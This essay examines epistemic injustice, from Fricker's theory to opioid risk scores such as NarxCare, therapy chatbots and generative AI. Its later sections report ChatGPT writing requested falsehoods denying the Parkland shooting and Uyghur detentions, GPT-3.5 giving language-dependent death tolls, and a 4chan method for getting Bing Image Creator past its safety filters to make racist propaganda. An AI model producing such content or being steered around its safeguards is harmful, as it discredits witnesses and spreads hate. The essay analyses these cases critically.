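# Epistemic injustice by AI systems against the people who use them and testify to them

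## What epistemic injustice is and how AI systems come to weigh people's word

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to people as knowers, that is, as people who have information, can pass it on, and can make sense of their own lives. One of the best-known illustrations is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935. Robinson, a young black man, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a machinery accident in his boyhood. Robinson used to do odd jobs for her without pay; one day she tried to kiss him, and he ran. When he tells the court that he did the jobs because he felt sorry for her, the all-white jury loses whatever trust it had in him, because in that town a black man may not pity a white woman. The jury convicts him.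 The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of the book that gave the subject its vocabulary, insists that the jurors really do disbelieve Robinson, rather than privately thinking him innocent.

Fricker calls this testimonial injustice. The hearers give the speaker's report less than due credence, which is the degree of belief that the evidence supports, given his actual reliability. This shortfall is a credibility deficit. It comes from identity prejudice, a bias against people as members of a social group that persists despite contrary evidence.

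Epistemic injustice does not require hostility. In Anthony Minghella's screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé, Dickie. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* recounts her evidence, which is that Ripley has the rings Dickie told her he would never take off. Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion by saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He means it kindly, but on Fricker's reading he silences her by drawing on a stereotype of women as intuitive and not quite rational, which both of them know, whether or not either believes it. Such stereotypes work on the imagination and can influence even a hearer who sincerely rejects them. Software can likewise carry an association that none of its makers would endorse.

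Some prejudices also affect more of a person's life than others. Fricker imagines referees at a science journal who dogmatically dislike a certain research method and mark down every author who uses it. Those authors suffer a testimonial injustice, but she calls it incidental because the prejudice does not affect the rest of their lives. Robinson's case is systematic because racial prejudice affects him in work, law and politics. Fricker focuses on systematic cases, but she notes that an incidental injustice can also ruin someone's life if it keeps recurring.

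The speaker may lose a trial or a promotion and, if it happens often enough, may lose confidence in their own judgement. Hearers also lose what the speaker knew. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) describes a real case. After Flint, Michigan, moved its water supply to the polluted Flint River, residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. Officials repeatedly dismissed the residents, who turned out to be right. The crisis gained national attention only after academic investigators found alarmingly high levels of lead.

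### Honest error and warranted doubt

A hearer can misjudge a speaker without doing the speaker an injustice. Fricker's example is an ethicist who looks up a new acquaintance, finds his name listed under medical sciences, and takes him for a medic, when he is actually an ethicist in a medical department. When he criticises a theory in her specialism, she gives his opinion less weight than she would give a colleague's. He has a credibility deficit, but only through bad luck. Fricker thinks that even if the hearer had searched carelessly, her mistake would be stupid but would not insult him as a knower, because nothing ethically bad went into it. Fricker admits that this is largely a matter of terminology, and that others may prefer to call innocent error a weak form of testimonial injustice. The admission matters for automated systems, where it may be hard to find any individual whose judgement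 was ethically bad.

A mistaken belief can become a prejudice if it persists despite contrary evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in which a boy called Solomon grows up in a small rural community believing that women are poor abstract thinkers. He meets nothing there to contradict this, so his belief is false but not irrational. He then goes to university and studies beside very capable women. If he still holds the belief after that, it has become a prejudice. One could test an AI system similarly by supplying evidence that a speaker is reliable and checking whether the system discounts their word less.

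Warranted doubt involves no credibility deficit. Fricker holds that hearers are obliged to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Hearers rarely have time to investigate each speaker, so they rely on generalisations about kinds of people, such as that family doctors tend to be right about common illnesses. Fricker sees nothing improper in using a generalisation that is reliable. If someone with a long record of false alarms raises another and is doubted, they have received the credibility they were due, however unpleasant the experience. This can look exactly like prejudice from the outside, and an observer can tell the two apart only with evidence of how reliable each speaker actually is.

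Fricker holds that a credibility excess, which is being given more credibility than one deserves, does not normally wrong the person who receives it. She argues that credibility, unlike money, is not generally in short supply, so there is no puzzle about how to divide it fairly. She allows one unusual exception, a member of a ruling elite whom everyone around him flatters until he becomes closed-minded and impervious to criticism. All these acts of deference together may wrong him, though no single one does. Other philosophers think she concedes too little. Emmalon Davis, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points to flattering stereotypes, such as the idea that Asians are good at mathematics, which inflate a person's credibility on one subject while confining them to it.

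For AI, the more pressing problem is excess credibility given to the machine. Kay and colleagues argue that testimonial injustice through an algorithm requires people to give the algorithm too much credibility and to believe it over the person it discredits. This is in tension with the claim that credibility is not scarce, because nobody can believe both a score and a person when the two contradict each other. Fricker herself describes Robinson's trial, her central case, as a zero-sum contest between his word and Ewell's, which shows how an excess on one side can produce a deficit on the other.

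### When the concepts are missing

Carmita Wood worked in Cornell University's department of nuclear physics in the 1970s, where a professor persistently made sexual advances toward her. She quit and applied for unemployment insurance. When she had to explain why she had left, she could not find the words and wrote that it was for personal reasons. Officials refused the claim. Women planning a public meeting about such behaviour then needed a name for it, and someone proposed "sexual harassment".

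Wood is Fricker's main example of hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means relating to interpretation). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her definition, by which a person suffers this injustice when prejudice in a society's shared concepts keeps a significant part of their experience from being collectively understood. Another of her examples is post-partum depression. Before medicine recognised it, husbands and doctors treated women who had it with suspicion, and the women themselves had few concepts for making sense of what was happening to them.

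On Fricker's account, hermeneutical injustice is purely structural, so no individual commits it. A missing concept harms only some of the people who lack it. Wood's harasser had no word for his conduct either, but that did him no harm. Fricker compares this to a state with free health care that leaves out dentistry. The gap is the same for every citizen, but only those who cannot pay for a dentist suffer from it. Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice can also compound each other. A woman who struggles to describe something that has no name sounds confused, and a hearer who already thinks women are unreliable will take her confusion as confirmation.

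Much of the later work starts from the observation that marginalised groups often do have concepts for their experience, but other people fail to take them up. Goetze (2018) calls this hermeneutical dissent in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, and distinguishes people who cannot make sense of an experience from people who understand it but cannot get it across. Kristie Dotson uses the term contributory injustice for cases where a group has its own concepts and others wilfully go on using tools that ignore them. Gaile Pohlhaus describes much the same refusal but focuses on the people who refuse. She calls it wilful hermeneutical ignorance, in which dominant groups keep misunderstanding experiences that people have already put into words. Dotson also named testimonial smothering, where speakers hold back what they know because they expect that nobody will believe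 or understand them.

Berenstain (2020), in *White Feminist Gaslighting*, argues that Fricker's history of sexual harassment leaves out the women of colour who had analysed it long before a group at Cornell named it, and that the omission itself fails to treat them as knowers. Berenstain also objects to Fricker's use of the phrase "epistemic bad luck" for a person whose poorly understood medical condition affects their social behaviour. Drawing on Shelley Tremain's work on disability, Berenstain argues that this person's trouble is the predictable result of how medicine treats disabled people. Kay and colleagues accept that Fricker neglected earlier Black feminist scholarship, and they credit Patricia Hill Collins with an account of the knowledge that Black women draw from lived experience, but they keep Fricker's framework because so much writing on algorithms builds on it. Fricker's definitions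 remain usable after this criticism, but it changes her example of Wood. If some women already understood workplace harassment, then part of what went wrong for Wood was that their understanding had not reached her or the officials who read her form. Her case is then closer to those Dotson and Pohlhaus describe than to one in which nobody yet had the concept.

Fricker's remedy is for individual hearers to develop the virtue of noticing and correcting for their own prejudice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Elizabeth Anderson objects that a credibility deficit can arise even where nobody is prejudiced. People favour their own group and come to share the outlook of those they talk to most. These tendencies are innocent enough, but when society segregates groups unequally, they leave the advantaged unable to understand what the disadvantaged say. Individual virtue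 will not fix that, so Anderson proposes integrating institutions.

### Putting a number on the deficit

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the credibility deficit a size. Its odds form is the simplest:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before anyone reports it. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the report supports the claim. It is how often people would make such a report if the claim were true, divided by how often they would make it if the claim were false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which the hearer should accept after hearing the report.

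Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and people make it 80% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 9 and the due credence is 47%. If a hearer assumes, out of prejudice, that people like this speaker make the claim 40% of the time when it is false, the ratio falls to 2 and the odds to 2 to 9. The hearer's credence is then 18%, a deficit of 29 percentage points. If the claim is a patient's report of illness and the hearer is a doctor who orders a test only when the probability of illness passes 25%, the prejudice keeps the patient from being tested.

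The discount compounds with each additional witness. With two independent witnesses, each as reliable as before, a fair hearer reaches 88% and the prejudiced hearer 31%. The prejudiced hearer needs three such witnesses to reach 47%, which the fair hearer reached after one.

Prejudice can also enter through the prior. A hearer who weighs the report correctly but has lowered the prior from 10% to 3% for no good reason arrives at 20%, almost the same result. Someone who sees only the final verdict cannot tell whether prejudice affected the prior or the weight given to the report.

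The arithmetic shows the size of a deficit but not its cause. If speakers of this kind really make the report falsely 40% of the time, then 18% is the due credence and there is no deficit. If the hearer got the 40% from a misprinted table, there is a deficit but no injustice. In a note, Fricker sympathises with C. A. J. Coady's doubt that any precise "credibility ratio" determines how far a hearer may believe a speaker. In ordinary conversation nobody knows these frequencies, and the figures above are only illustrations.

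The formula also doesn't cover every kind of epistemic injustice. A hearer can use it to revise the probability of a claim only if they can already formulate that claim, and the officials who read Carmita Wood's form had no such claim to assess. Testimonial smothering causes a different distortion. A hearer who expects 80% of people to speak up when something is true will count silence as evidence against it. With the numbers above, the hearer's estimate will drop from 10% to about 2%. If the person kept quiet because she expected disbelief, her silence has misled the hearer too.

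### Where AI systems meet testimony

An AI system can handle a person's testimony as an assistant, a scoring system, or a generator of text and images, and each role raises different problems.

An AI assistant replies directly to the person whose word it is weighing. When someone tells a chatbot that a new medicine makes her dizzy, or that her manager is pushing her out, the reply may accept her account, question it, or explain it away. She can see from the reply how much weight the system gave her account, and she can argue back. Kay and colleagues found only one earlier study of epistemic injustice in generative AI, by De Proost and Pozzi, which dealt with this setting and with how a conversational system might come to dominate the exchange. Problems can also arise before a system weighs what someone says. Kay and colleagues cite speech recognition research in which African American users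 had difficulty controlling voice-activated devices unless they changed the way they spoke.

A scoring system can affect how a human decision-maker weighs what someone says. Software for predicting opioid misuse gives a clinician a risk score, which the clinician has already seen when the patient says she is in pain. Kay and colleagues report Pozzi's criticism that such software determines what counts as addiction or pain without any person taking part, and so affects concepts as well as credibility. They also describe a prisoner whom the authorities wrongly refused parole on the strength of COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. He gave the human supervisors evidence for his case, but he stayed in prison. The philosophers Symons and Alvarado, who examined the episode, put much of the blame on opacity, since people who cannot see how a score was produced have little basis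 for challenging it.

In Bayesian terms, the score changes the clinician's prior. If it leads her to start at 2% where 10% would be right, an honest report with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises her estimate only to 14%, and she may sincerely feel that she listened. A good score improves her judgement even when it lowers her credence, so whether the patient has suffered a credibility deficit depends on whether the 2% was well founded.

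A generator produces text or images about events to which other people have testified, and those people are usually not in the conversation. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write up 100 known falsehoods, and it did so for 80. That March, running on GPT-4, it did so for all 100. One text repeated the claim that the victims of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and their grieving families were hired "crisis actors". ChatGPT also complied with a request for propaganda denying the mass detention of Uyghurs in China, for which there are extensive eyewitness accounts. Kay and colleagues, who report these tests, concede that the tests simulated misinformation and were not authentic cases of injustice, since the testers had asked for the falsehoods. The models are also more than three years old, so their failure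 rates are weak evidence about current ones. The tests do show how a machine can contradict witnesses in front of readers who will never meet them.

The contradiction can be less blatant. Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 in different languages how many people had died in particular airstrikes. Its figures were lower on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, for a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish militants, and lower in Hebrew than in Arabic for Israeli strikes. The existence of AI generators also gives sceptics a new pretext for discounting people's word, even when no AI system has discounted it. For example, a candidate for the US Congress in Missouri claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder by police was a deepfake, a fabricated recording made with AI.

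These roles can overlap in one product. A hospital chatbot might take a patient's history and send the doctor a summary with a risk flag. It is then an assistant to the patient and a scoring system to the doctor, and it could treat the patient's report fairly in the conversation but unfairly in the summary.

Four positions have formed on whether any of this amounts to epistemic injustice and, if so, who commits it. The first is that AI systems wrong people directly when they give a report less credence than it deserves because of who made it. The second is that the deeper wrong lies in concepts, because a system that lacks a concept for a person's experience, or imposes its own, can fail that person even while believing everything they say. The third is that a program is not a hearer and has no prejudices, and that only the people and institutions who build and use it can commit the injustice.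 The fourth is that doubt is often warranted, and that a system that believes people too readily is more dangerous than one that questions them.

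## The view that AI systems wrong people by discounting their reports

The most detailed argument that AI systems wrong people by discounting their word concerns opioid painkillers. Most American states require doctors and pharmacists to check a state database before they supply a controlled drug. These databases, called prescription drug monitoring programmes, record who has received which drugs, partly to detect "doctor shopping", in which a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors at once. More than 20 states also use NarxCare, software from Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss) that turns a patient's record into scores between 000 and 999. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that doctors let such scores outweigh what patients tell them, and that this does the patients a testimonial injustice.

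### Kathryn's score

Pozzi builds her argument on the case of Kathryn, reported in WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021). Kathryn was a 32-year-old psychology student in Michigan with endometriosis, a progressive disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. She took oral opioids when the pain required them. In July 2020 she went to hospital in agony. Doctors admitted her to watch for an ovarian cyst and gave her intravenous opioids. On the fourth day a female staff member told her that she would get no more. She said Kathryn seemed not to realise how high some of her scores were and obviously needed help unrelated to pain. The hospital discharged Kathryn while she was still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report.

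Kathryn says she was not doctor shopping. The only other doctor she saw was her psychiatrist. She did take a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for post-traumatic stress disorder, and combining benzodiazepines with opioids is a known risk factor for overdose. She eventually came to suspect that her dogs' prescriptions had raised her score. Vets had prescribed opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates for her two old retrievers, and an animal's prescriptions are recorded under its owner's name. Her records may therefore have resembled those of someone getting large doses of several drugs from many doctors. She could not see how the score was calculated, so this remains her best guess, and Appriss told WIRED that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise anyone's score.

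The hospital plainly treated Kathryn badly, but Pozzi thinks that calling this an unfair denial of care is incomplete. Kathryn knew that she was not addicted and had never misused drugs, which bore directly on the decision, but she could do nothing with that knowledge. By her account, the hospital sent her home before she understood what the scores were, let alone disputed them. One might object that nobody can disbelieve a denial they have not heard. Pozzi would answer from her account of what doctors owe patients, which she takes from the philosopher Lani Watson. Doctors have a duty to seek information from patients as well as to receive it, so a doctor who does not ask has already failed the patient as a source of knowledge.

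### From a risk score to a judgement of honesty

Chronic pain often leaves nothing to measure, unlike a broken bone that shows on an X-ray, so the patient's report may be the only evidence. The doctor then relies on what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness, features that hearers use as signs of whether a speaker can be believed. Some of these markers have been very bad. In seventeenth-century England, people took being a gentleman as a sign of truthfulness, which counted against every woman. Pain medicine has bad markers too. Pozzi cites research showing that clinicians often underestimate women's pain, and a study by Trawalter and colleagues that linked the undertreatment of black patients to false beliefs about how much pain they can endure. The stigma of addiction adds to the suspicion when a patient asks for opioids.

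Pozzi argues that a numerical score, though it looks neutral, itself becomes a marker of trustworthiness. A patient with a high score has to overcome it before anything she says will count, while one with a low score is listened to.

Pozzi's evidence that clinicians behave this way comes from studies published between 2014 and 2017. Leichtling and colleagues found that clinicians who saw a worrying profile for a new patient reported declining to prescribe, except for acute conditions that they could verify. That exception fits Pozzi's argument well, because it means clinicians relied on the database in just those cases where the patient's word was the main evidence. Hildebran and colleagues, as Pozzi reads them, found that the way clinicians discussed such data tended to cut the conversation short and create distrust. But the finding she quotes from Leichtling and colleagues concerns monitoring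 profiles, which can worry a doctor without any algorithm. A list showing six prescribers in a month is direct evidence, while a risk score is an inference from that list. The studies make it plausible that doctors would defer to a score, but they do not measure how much a score influences doctors beyond the list itself.

Pozzi accepts that a doctor with a valid reason for distrust may disregard what a patient says without wronging anyone. Her argument therefore depends on whether a high score is a valid reason, and she gives several grounds for thinking it is not.

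One is opacity, since the company had not disclosed which facts go into the score or how much each one counts, so a doctor cannot check the score against the patient's explanation. If Kathryn's doctors had known that veterinary prescriptions were raising her score, one question about pets would have cleared the matter up. Some states require NarxCare to mark such prescriptions with a paw print or an animal icon, though WIRED reported that they apparently still counted towards the total.

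Pozzi also objects that the score rests on correlations in a population. It applies to a patient what is true on average of people who share certain attributes with her, such as having seen many doctors. Pozzi holds that nobody may make this inference without considering the patient's own circumstances. Taken strictly, this would rule out too much, because Fricker allows hearers to rely on reliable generalisations about kinds of people. The objection is strongest against a doctor who relies on the generalisation alone when the patient is present and can provide better evidence.

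Automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's output to other evidence without good reason, makes stopping there more likely. Pozzi quotes research by Haines and colleagues, who found that health workers may favour an automated tool's output even where it contradicts their own training. Bobby Mukkamala, then president-elect of the American Medical Association, similarly told Medscape in *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025) that many people give NarxCare much more emphasis than it should have.

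### How much a high score proves

The economist Angela Kilby studied how accurate such scores could be. She had no access to NarxCare's model, so, as WIRED reports, she built a similar one from the insurance claims of about 7 million people and trained it to recognise those later diagnosed with opioid use disorder, the medical term for opioid addiction. Of the people flagged as high risk, 11% had the diagnosis when she flagged only the top 1% of scores, and fewer than 5% had it when she flagged the top 5%.

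A test of a different product gave a similar result. In *External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) followed 704,764 patients in three health systems to test the opioid risk score sold by Epic, a maker of electronic health records. Anson reports in *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* that the model flagged 2,665 patients as high risk, 185 of whom overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid use disorder within a year. It missed the other 2,177 patients who had one of these outcomes.

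These counts are enough to apply Bayes' rule. About 1 patient in 300 had the outcome. The model flagged 7.8% of those patients and 0.35% of everyone else, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 22, which is strong evidence by ordinary standards. But because the outcome is so rare, only about 7% of flagged patients had it. If a flagged patient says that she is not addicted and her doctor has only the flag to go on, the doctor should still think she is very likely telling the truth. A doctor who concludes from the flag that she is probably lying creates a large credibility deficit. The true figure for addiction could be higher than 7%, since some people with an addiction never get a diagnosis, but it would have to be many times higher for disbelief to be reasonable.

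A 7% risk of addiction or overdose may justify caution, such as closer monitoring or a different drug, even if the doctor believes everything the patient says. Lynn Webster, who designed an earlier questionnaire called the Opioid Risk Tool, says he meant it only to show which patients to watch more closely. A refused prescription is therefore weak evidence that the doctor disbelieved the patient. There is more evidence in Kathryn's case, because the staff member told her outright that she needed a different kind of help. Kathryn also says she can tell when a new doctor or pharmacist has seen her score, because the conversation starts to resemble one between a detective and a suspect.

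Even if NarxCare's scores were perfectly accurate, they would not show whether a patient is honest. According to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions*, the product's Overdose Risk Score compares a patient's prescription record with the records of people who died of an unintentional overdose. A patient who takes an opioid and a sedative exactly as prescribed may closely resemble those people, so her score may correctly reflect her risk even though she is telling the truth. The company says that the score does not predict what will happen to a patient and should not be the sole justification for refusing medication.

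### Whether the score carries a prejudice

On Fricker's account, a credibility deficit is a testimonial injustice only if it comes from identity prejudice. Pozzi argues that the scores meet this condition because the software uses a patient's criminal history, and the police arrest members of racial minorities disproportionately often. She takes this from the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, whose *Dosing Discrimination* (2022) lists criminal history, sexual trauma, method of payment and distance travelled for treatment among the factors that raise a score.

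Bamboo Health disputes this, saying that NarxCare has never contained criminal records, medical claims or histories of sexual assault, and that its analytics do not use payment method. The company's past statements make it hard to know what to believe. Appriss said in promotional material that the model's data "may include" criminal justice records, and a 2018 company blog post mentioned distances between doctor, pharmacist and home. When WIRED asked in 2021, Appriss answered that no state had chosen to add outside data and that the scores did not use distance. Oliva replied that people should at least be able to believe what the company says on its own website. If the current account is right, Pozzi's argument about criminal records and race loses its main support.

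People with serious illnesses have a better documented complaint. They see more specialists and use more pharmacies, a pattern that resembles doctor shopping. WIRED cites a study in which 20% of the patients most likely to be flagged for doctor shopping had cancer. Kate Nicholson of the National Pain Advocacy Center, quoted in *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes*, says patients of group practices can appear to have many prescribers when they have attended only one clinic. Elizabeth Amirault, a patient who believes her scores affected her care, told KFF Health News in *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* that her illness, her several surgeries and her several doctors all count against her.

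One mark of a prejudice is that it persists despite contrary evidence. Kilby found that models like hers flag people who have accumulated many risk factors over a lifetime, even when those people have taken opioids for years without trouble. If so, the models resemble a prejudice in giving little weight to a patient's long record of reliability. Appriss says its algorithm concentrates on rapid changes and gives less weight to long-stable prescriptions. An outsider could check that claim by giving the model records that differ only in how long the patient has used opioids safely.

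Kathryn's score fits Fricker's definition imperfectly. If the dogs' prescriptions caused it, the cause was a clerical confusion, and Fricker would ordinarily call the resulting credibility deficit bad luck. Pozzi can include the case because she defines testimonial injustice more widely, as withholding credence for reasons that are "epistemically invalid", and identity prejudice is only one such reason. This wider test covers more of what patients complain about, but it needs another way to separate injustice from honest error. Pozzi looks to how institutions handle the error, and on this view a mistake is more than bad luck when the patient cannot see, contest or escape it. She quotes Elizabeth Anderson's point that exclusion becomes structural when institutions shut people out without anyone having to decide to do so.

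How far patients lack recourse is also in dispute. Bamboo Health describes the Overdose Risk Score as a logistic regression with ten inputs, a simple statistical model that adds up weighted factors. A model this simple does not need to be a black box. The company says it gives its clients the inputs and weights, but those clients are mainly states and pharmacies, and patients have no direct access to their scores. Patients can ask the state for the underlying records and request corrections. Oliva told WIRED in 2021 that states had made this very difficult, and some did not allow corrections at all. Kathryn was still trying to clear her record a year after her discharge.

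### Gillett's and Nguyen's objections

Doctors disbelieved patients who reported pain long before risk scores existed, and Pozzi's own examples about women and black patients are cases of this kind. George Gillett (2023) objects, from the perspective of psychiatry, that her criticism of risk scores idealises ordinary medical practice. Pozzi quotes him as saying that traditional psychiatric practice is "far from a utopia". She also takes him to deny that an injustice caused by software differs essentially from one a doctor commits unaided.

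Pozzi's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, reprints her reply. She agrees that ordinary practice is full of testimonial injustice and says she never meant to suggest otherwise. In her view, software spreads a single error further and makes it harder to undo. If one prejudiced doctor refuses a patient, another doctor can notice and correct the mistake, but if every doctor reads the same score, a second opinion will repeat it.

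Some invented figures show the difference. If three doctors in ten would wrongly refuse a particular patient, each for their own reasons, the chance that five doctors would all refuse her is 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400. If every doctor instead follows a shared score that is wrong about three patients in ten, a single visit is just as likely to go wrong, but the chance of five refusals in a row rises to three in ten. Gillett could answer that human prejudices are not independent either. If most doctors share a stereotype about women's pain, a woman who seeks a second opinion gains much less than the 1 in 400 figure suggests. The difference is therefore one of degree, though it may be large.

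Ryan Ward's experience, another of WIRED's cases, supports both sides. Ward takes buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction that is itself an opioid and can raise a patient's score. After his usual pharmacy stopped stocking it in 2018, he tried six others, and all turned him away. At the next one, he showed the pharmacist his LinkedIn page, which described his work as a recovery advocate, and explained what had happened. She looked at his very high Overdose Risk Score, saw that it made no sense to withhold a drug that prevents overdoses, and filled the prescription. One pharmacist was therefore able to do what Pozzi says individuals cannot. But Ward had to show that he was respectable before he got that hearing, and three years later other pharmacies were still refusing him.

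Pozzi's second reply to Gillett is that doctors have no grounds for overruling a red flag unless they can judge a patient's honesty independently of the score. She adds that she does not object to machine learning in medicine as such, and that Gillett's psychiatric example, in which software helps patients understand their own condition, could be beneficial. Comparing how far doctors believe similar patients with and without a score would settle the disagreement, but neither of them offers that comparison. The result could favour the software, since, as WIRED points out, a fair predictor might in theory help black patients whom doctors now wrongly suspect of seeking drugs.

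Another commentator, Nguyen, argues that Pozzi pays too little attention to automation bias, which Nguyen considers the central problem. If the problem lies in doctors' attitudes, then training them about the software's limits should help. Pozzi replies that even a doctor who distrusted the score would find it extremely hard to override, because the law requires doctors to follow the programmes' recommendations. This seems to overstate the law. WIRED reports that most states require doctors to consult the database or risk losing their licence, and Bamboo Health says that the decision stays with the doctor. But the authorities can also prosecute doctors who prescribe more than their peers or who prescribe to patients with high scores, so even a sceptical doctor has a strong reason to prescribe cautiously, which training would not remove. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness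 and medical machine learning* (2024) takes the institutional explanation further and argues that opacity in medical institutions themselves can produce new forms of testimonial injustice.

### What has changed since 2023

The practice that Pozzi criticised continues. Bamboo Health says that the states and five of the six major American pharmacy chains use NarxCare. According to the American Medical Association, doctors, pharmacists and other authorised users queried monitoring programmes 1.4 billion times in 2023, up from 61.5 million in 2014. Bamboo Health also now claims scientific support, and its *External Validation of NarxCare as Useful Clinical Decision Support Tool* cites a study led by Gerald Cochran in *Drug and Alcohol Dependence*. Such validation usually concerns whether a score tracks overdose risk, and a score could do that well without showing whether a patient is honest.

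Critics have tried to bring the software under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy, a non-profit organisation, petitioned the agency to take NarxCare off the market. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) reported a lawyer's warning that classing NarxCare as a device could bring the FDA into conflict with state laws. The agency declined the petition on procedural grounds, saying that such petitions cannot be used to request enforcement action. In spring 2025 The Doctor Patient Forum, a group for people with pain, filed another, asking the FDA to decide whether NarxCare is a medical device and to make companies disclose their algorithms for independent review. By May the petition had drawn more than 1,000 comments. Bamboo Health maintains that Congress has exempted this kind of software.

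In 2017 the group's vice president, Beverly Schechtman, was in hospital with kidney stones, and a doctor asked why she took both opioids and benzodiazepines. She told him that she had post-traumatic stress disorder and, when he pressed her, that she had been sexually abused as a child. She recalls him answering that he could not give her intravenous pain relief because abuse raises the risk of addiction. The original Opioid Risk Tool counted childhood sexual abuse as a risk factor, but only for women, because Webster had found no comparable study of men. The doctor discounted Schechtman's record of some 20 years of using opioids on and off without becoming addicted. But he apparently believed everything she told him about the abuse and refused her the treatment because of it, which gives a patient in her position good reason to say less next time.

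### Therapy chatbots

Dotson calls it testimonial smothering when people hold back for this sort of reason. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and the Potential for Epistemic Injustice*, De Proost and Pozzi (2023) predict that chatbots offering psychotherapy will cause it. They were responding to Sedlakova and Trachsel, who had suggested that a chatbot can easily gain "epistemic supremacy" in a conversation because it can supply far more data and analysis than any human can.

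De Proost and Pozzi describe how this could harm a user. Someone seeking help explains how she feels, but the chatbot misses her exact meaning and she feels unheard. If this keeps happening, she may start to trust her own account less, because the system seems so much more knowledgeable than she is. A human therapist who later joins the treatment may believe the chatbot's assessment over her. Eventually she stops trying to explain. De Proost and Pozzi think this is most likely with sensitive matters such as thoughts of self-harm or suicide, where silence is also most dangerous. They add that this can happen even if the chatbot only conducts the first interview, because it still determines which of the patient's statements count as relevant symptoms, and the therapist starts from that record.

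De Proost and Pozzi's argument is a prediction; they present no data from users and note that hardly anyone had tested these tools empirically. Some of its steps are weaker than others. A chatbot can misunderstand a user without disbelieving her, and many people feel misunderstood by human therapists without losing confidence in their own minds. The argument also assumes that a chatbot has "limited, pre-determined options" for responding. That described scripted therapy programs fairly, but a chatbot built on a large language model composes its replies freely and can ask what the user meant. It may still misunderstand her, but she can correct it in her own words.

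The handover to a human therapist does not depend on how the chatbot works. It has the same structure as the opioid case, with the chatbot's summary in place of the score, and a fluent summary may be harder to doubt than a number. Researchers could test this part most directly, by giving therapists the same patient statement with and without a conflicting summary and asking how far they believe the patient. Smothering is harder to study because the accounts of people who have gone quiet are missing. Researchers would have to ask users what they left out and why. Some users may have told a chatbot things they would hide from a person, which would count against the forecast.

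In her dissertation, Pozzi considers more than testimony. She examines Karim, a mental health chatbot for vulnerable populations, and argues that such users may lack the chance to take part in the exchange as contributors. She calls this participatory injustice and proposes that designers treat participation as a capability the system must give its users.

### Witnesses outside the conversation

Kathryn could at least find out that she had a score, but people whose testimony a generative AI system contradicts in someone else's chat may never learn of it. Kay and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen, along with two other kinds of epistemic injustice that concern missing concepts and unequal access to information.

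Kay and colleagues use the term amplified testimonial injustice for cases where a model reproduces prejudices from its training data. Text scraped from the web contains many attempts to discredit particular groups, and it over-represents the people who already dominate online. A model trained on it can repeat the discrediting claims to a vast audience, in a tone that readers take for objectivity, even if nobody intends it. Manipulative testimonial injustice requires a person who deliberately steers the model into fabricating something, for instance with prompts that get around its safety filters. Kay and colleagues mention a guide on the message board 4chan that explained how to make white supremacist memes with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. Researchers at the investigative group Bellingcat followed the method and obtained antisemitic, Islamophobic and racist propaganda.

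Kay and colleagues' main examples of the amplified form are the texts about Parkland and the Uyghurs that ChatGPT produced in NewsGuard's 2023 tests. The Uyghur text described the camps as "vocational education and training centers" set up to deal with terrorism, though witnesses had reported forced labour, forced birth control and family separation. Kay and colleagues trace the "crisis actors" story about Parkland to the broadcaster Alex Jones, who claimed that the government was using the families to promote gun control.

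These examples do not fit neatly into Kay and colleagues' own definitions. Kay and colleagues classify the texts as amplified because the model had memorised the stories and did not have to invent them, but NewsGuard's testers asked for the falsehoods, which is how the manipulative form begins. A text can be both, since the slander may come from the training data and the decision to produce it from the user. The distinction is more useful for choosing a remedy. Watermarks and automated fact-checking, which Kay and colleagues recommend for countering manipulation, will do little for a user who asks an innocent question and receives an old slander in reply. Auditors of the amplified form would have to ask innocent questions, such as what happened at Parkland, and count how often the answers cast doubt on the families.

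The testers had asked for the Uyghur text from the point of view of the Chinese Communist Party, so they knew that it was propaganda. The witnesses lose credibility only when someone passes the text on without the prompt and readers believe it. Kay and colleagues cite survey research suggesting that many readers might believe it, since AI-generated propaganda can be as persuasive as articles by professional propagandists.

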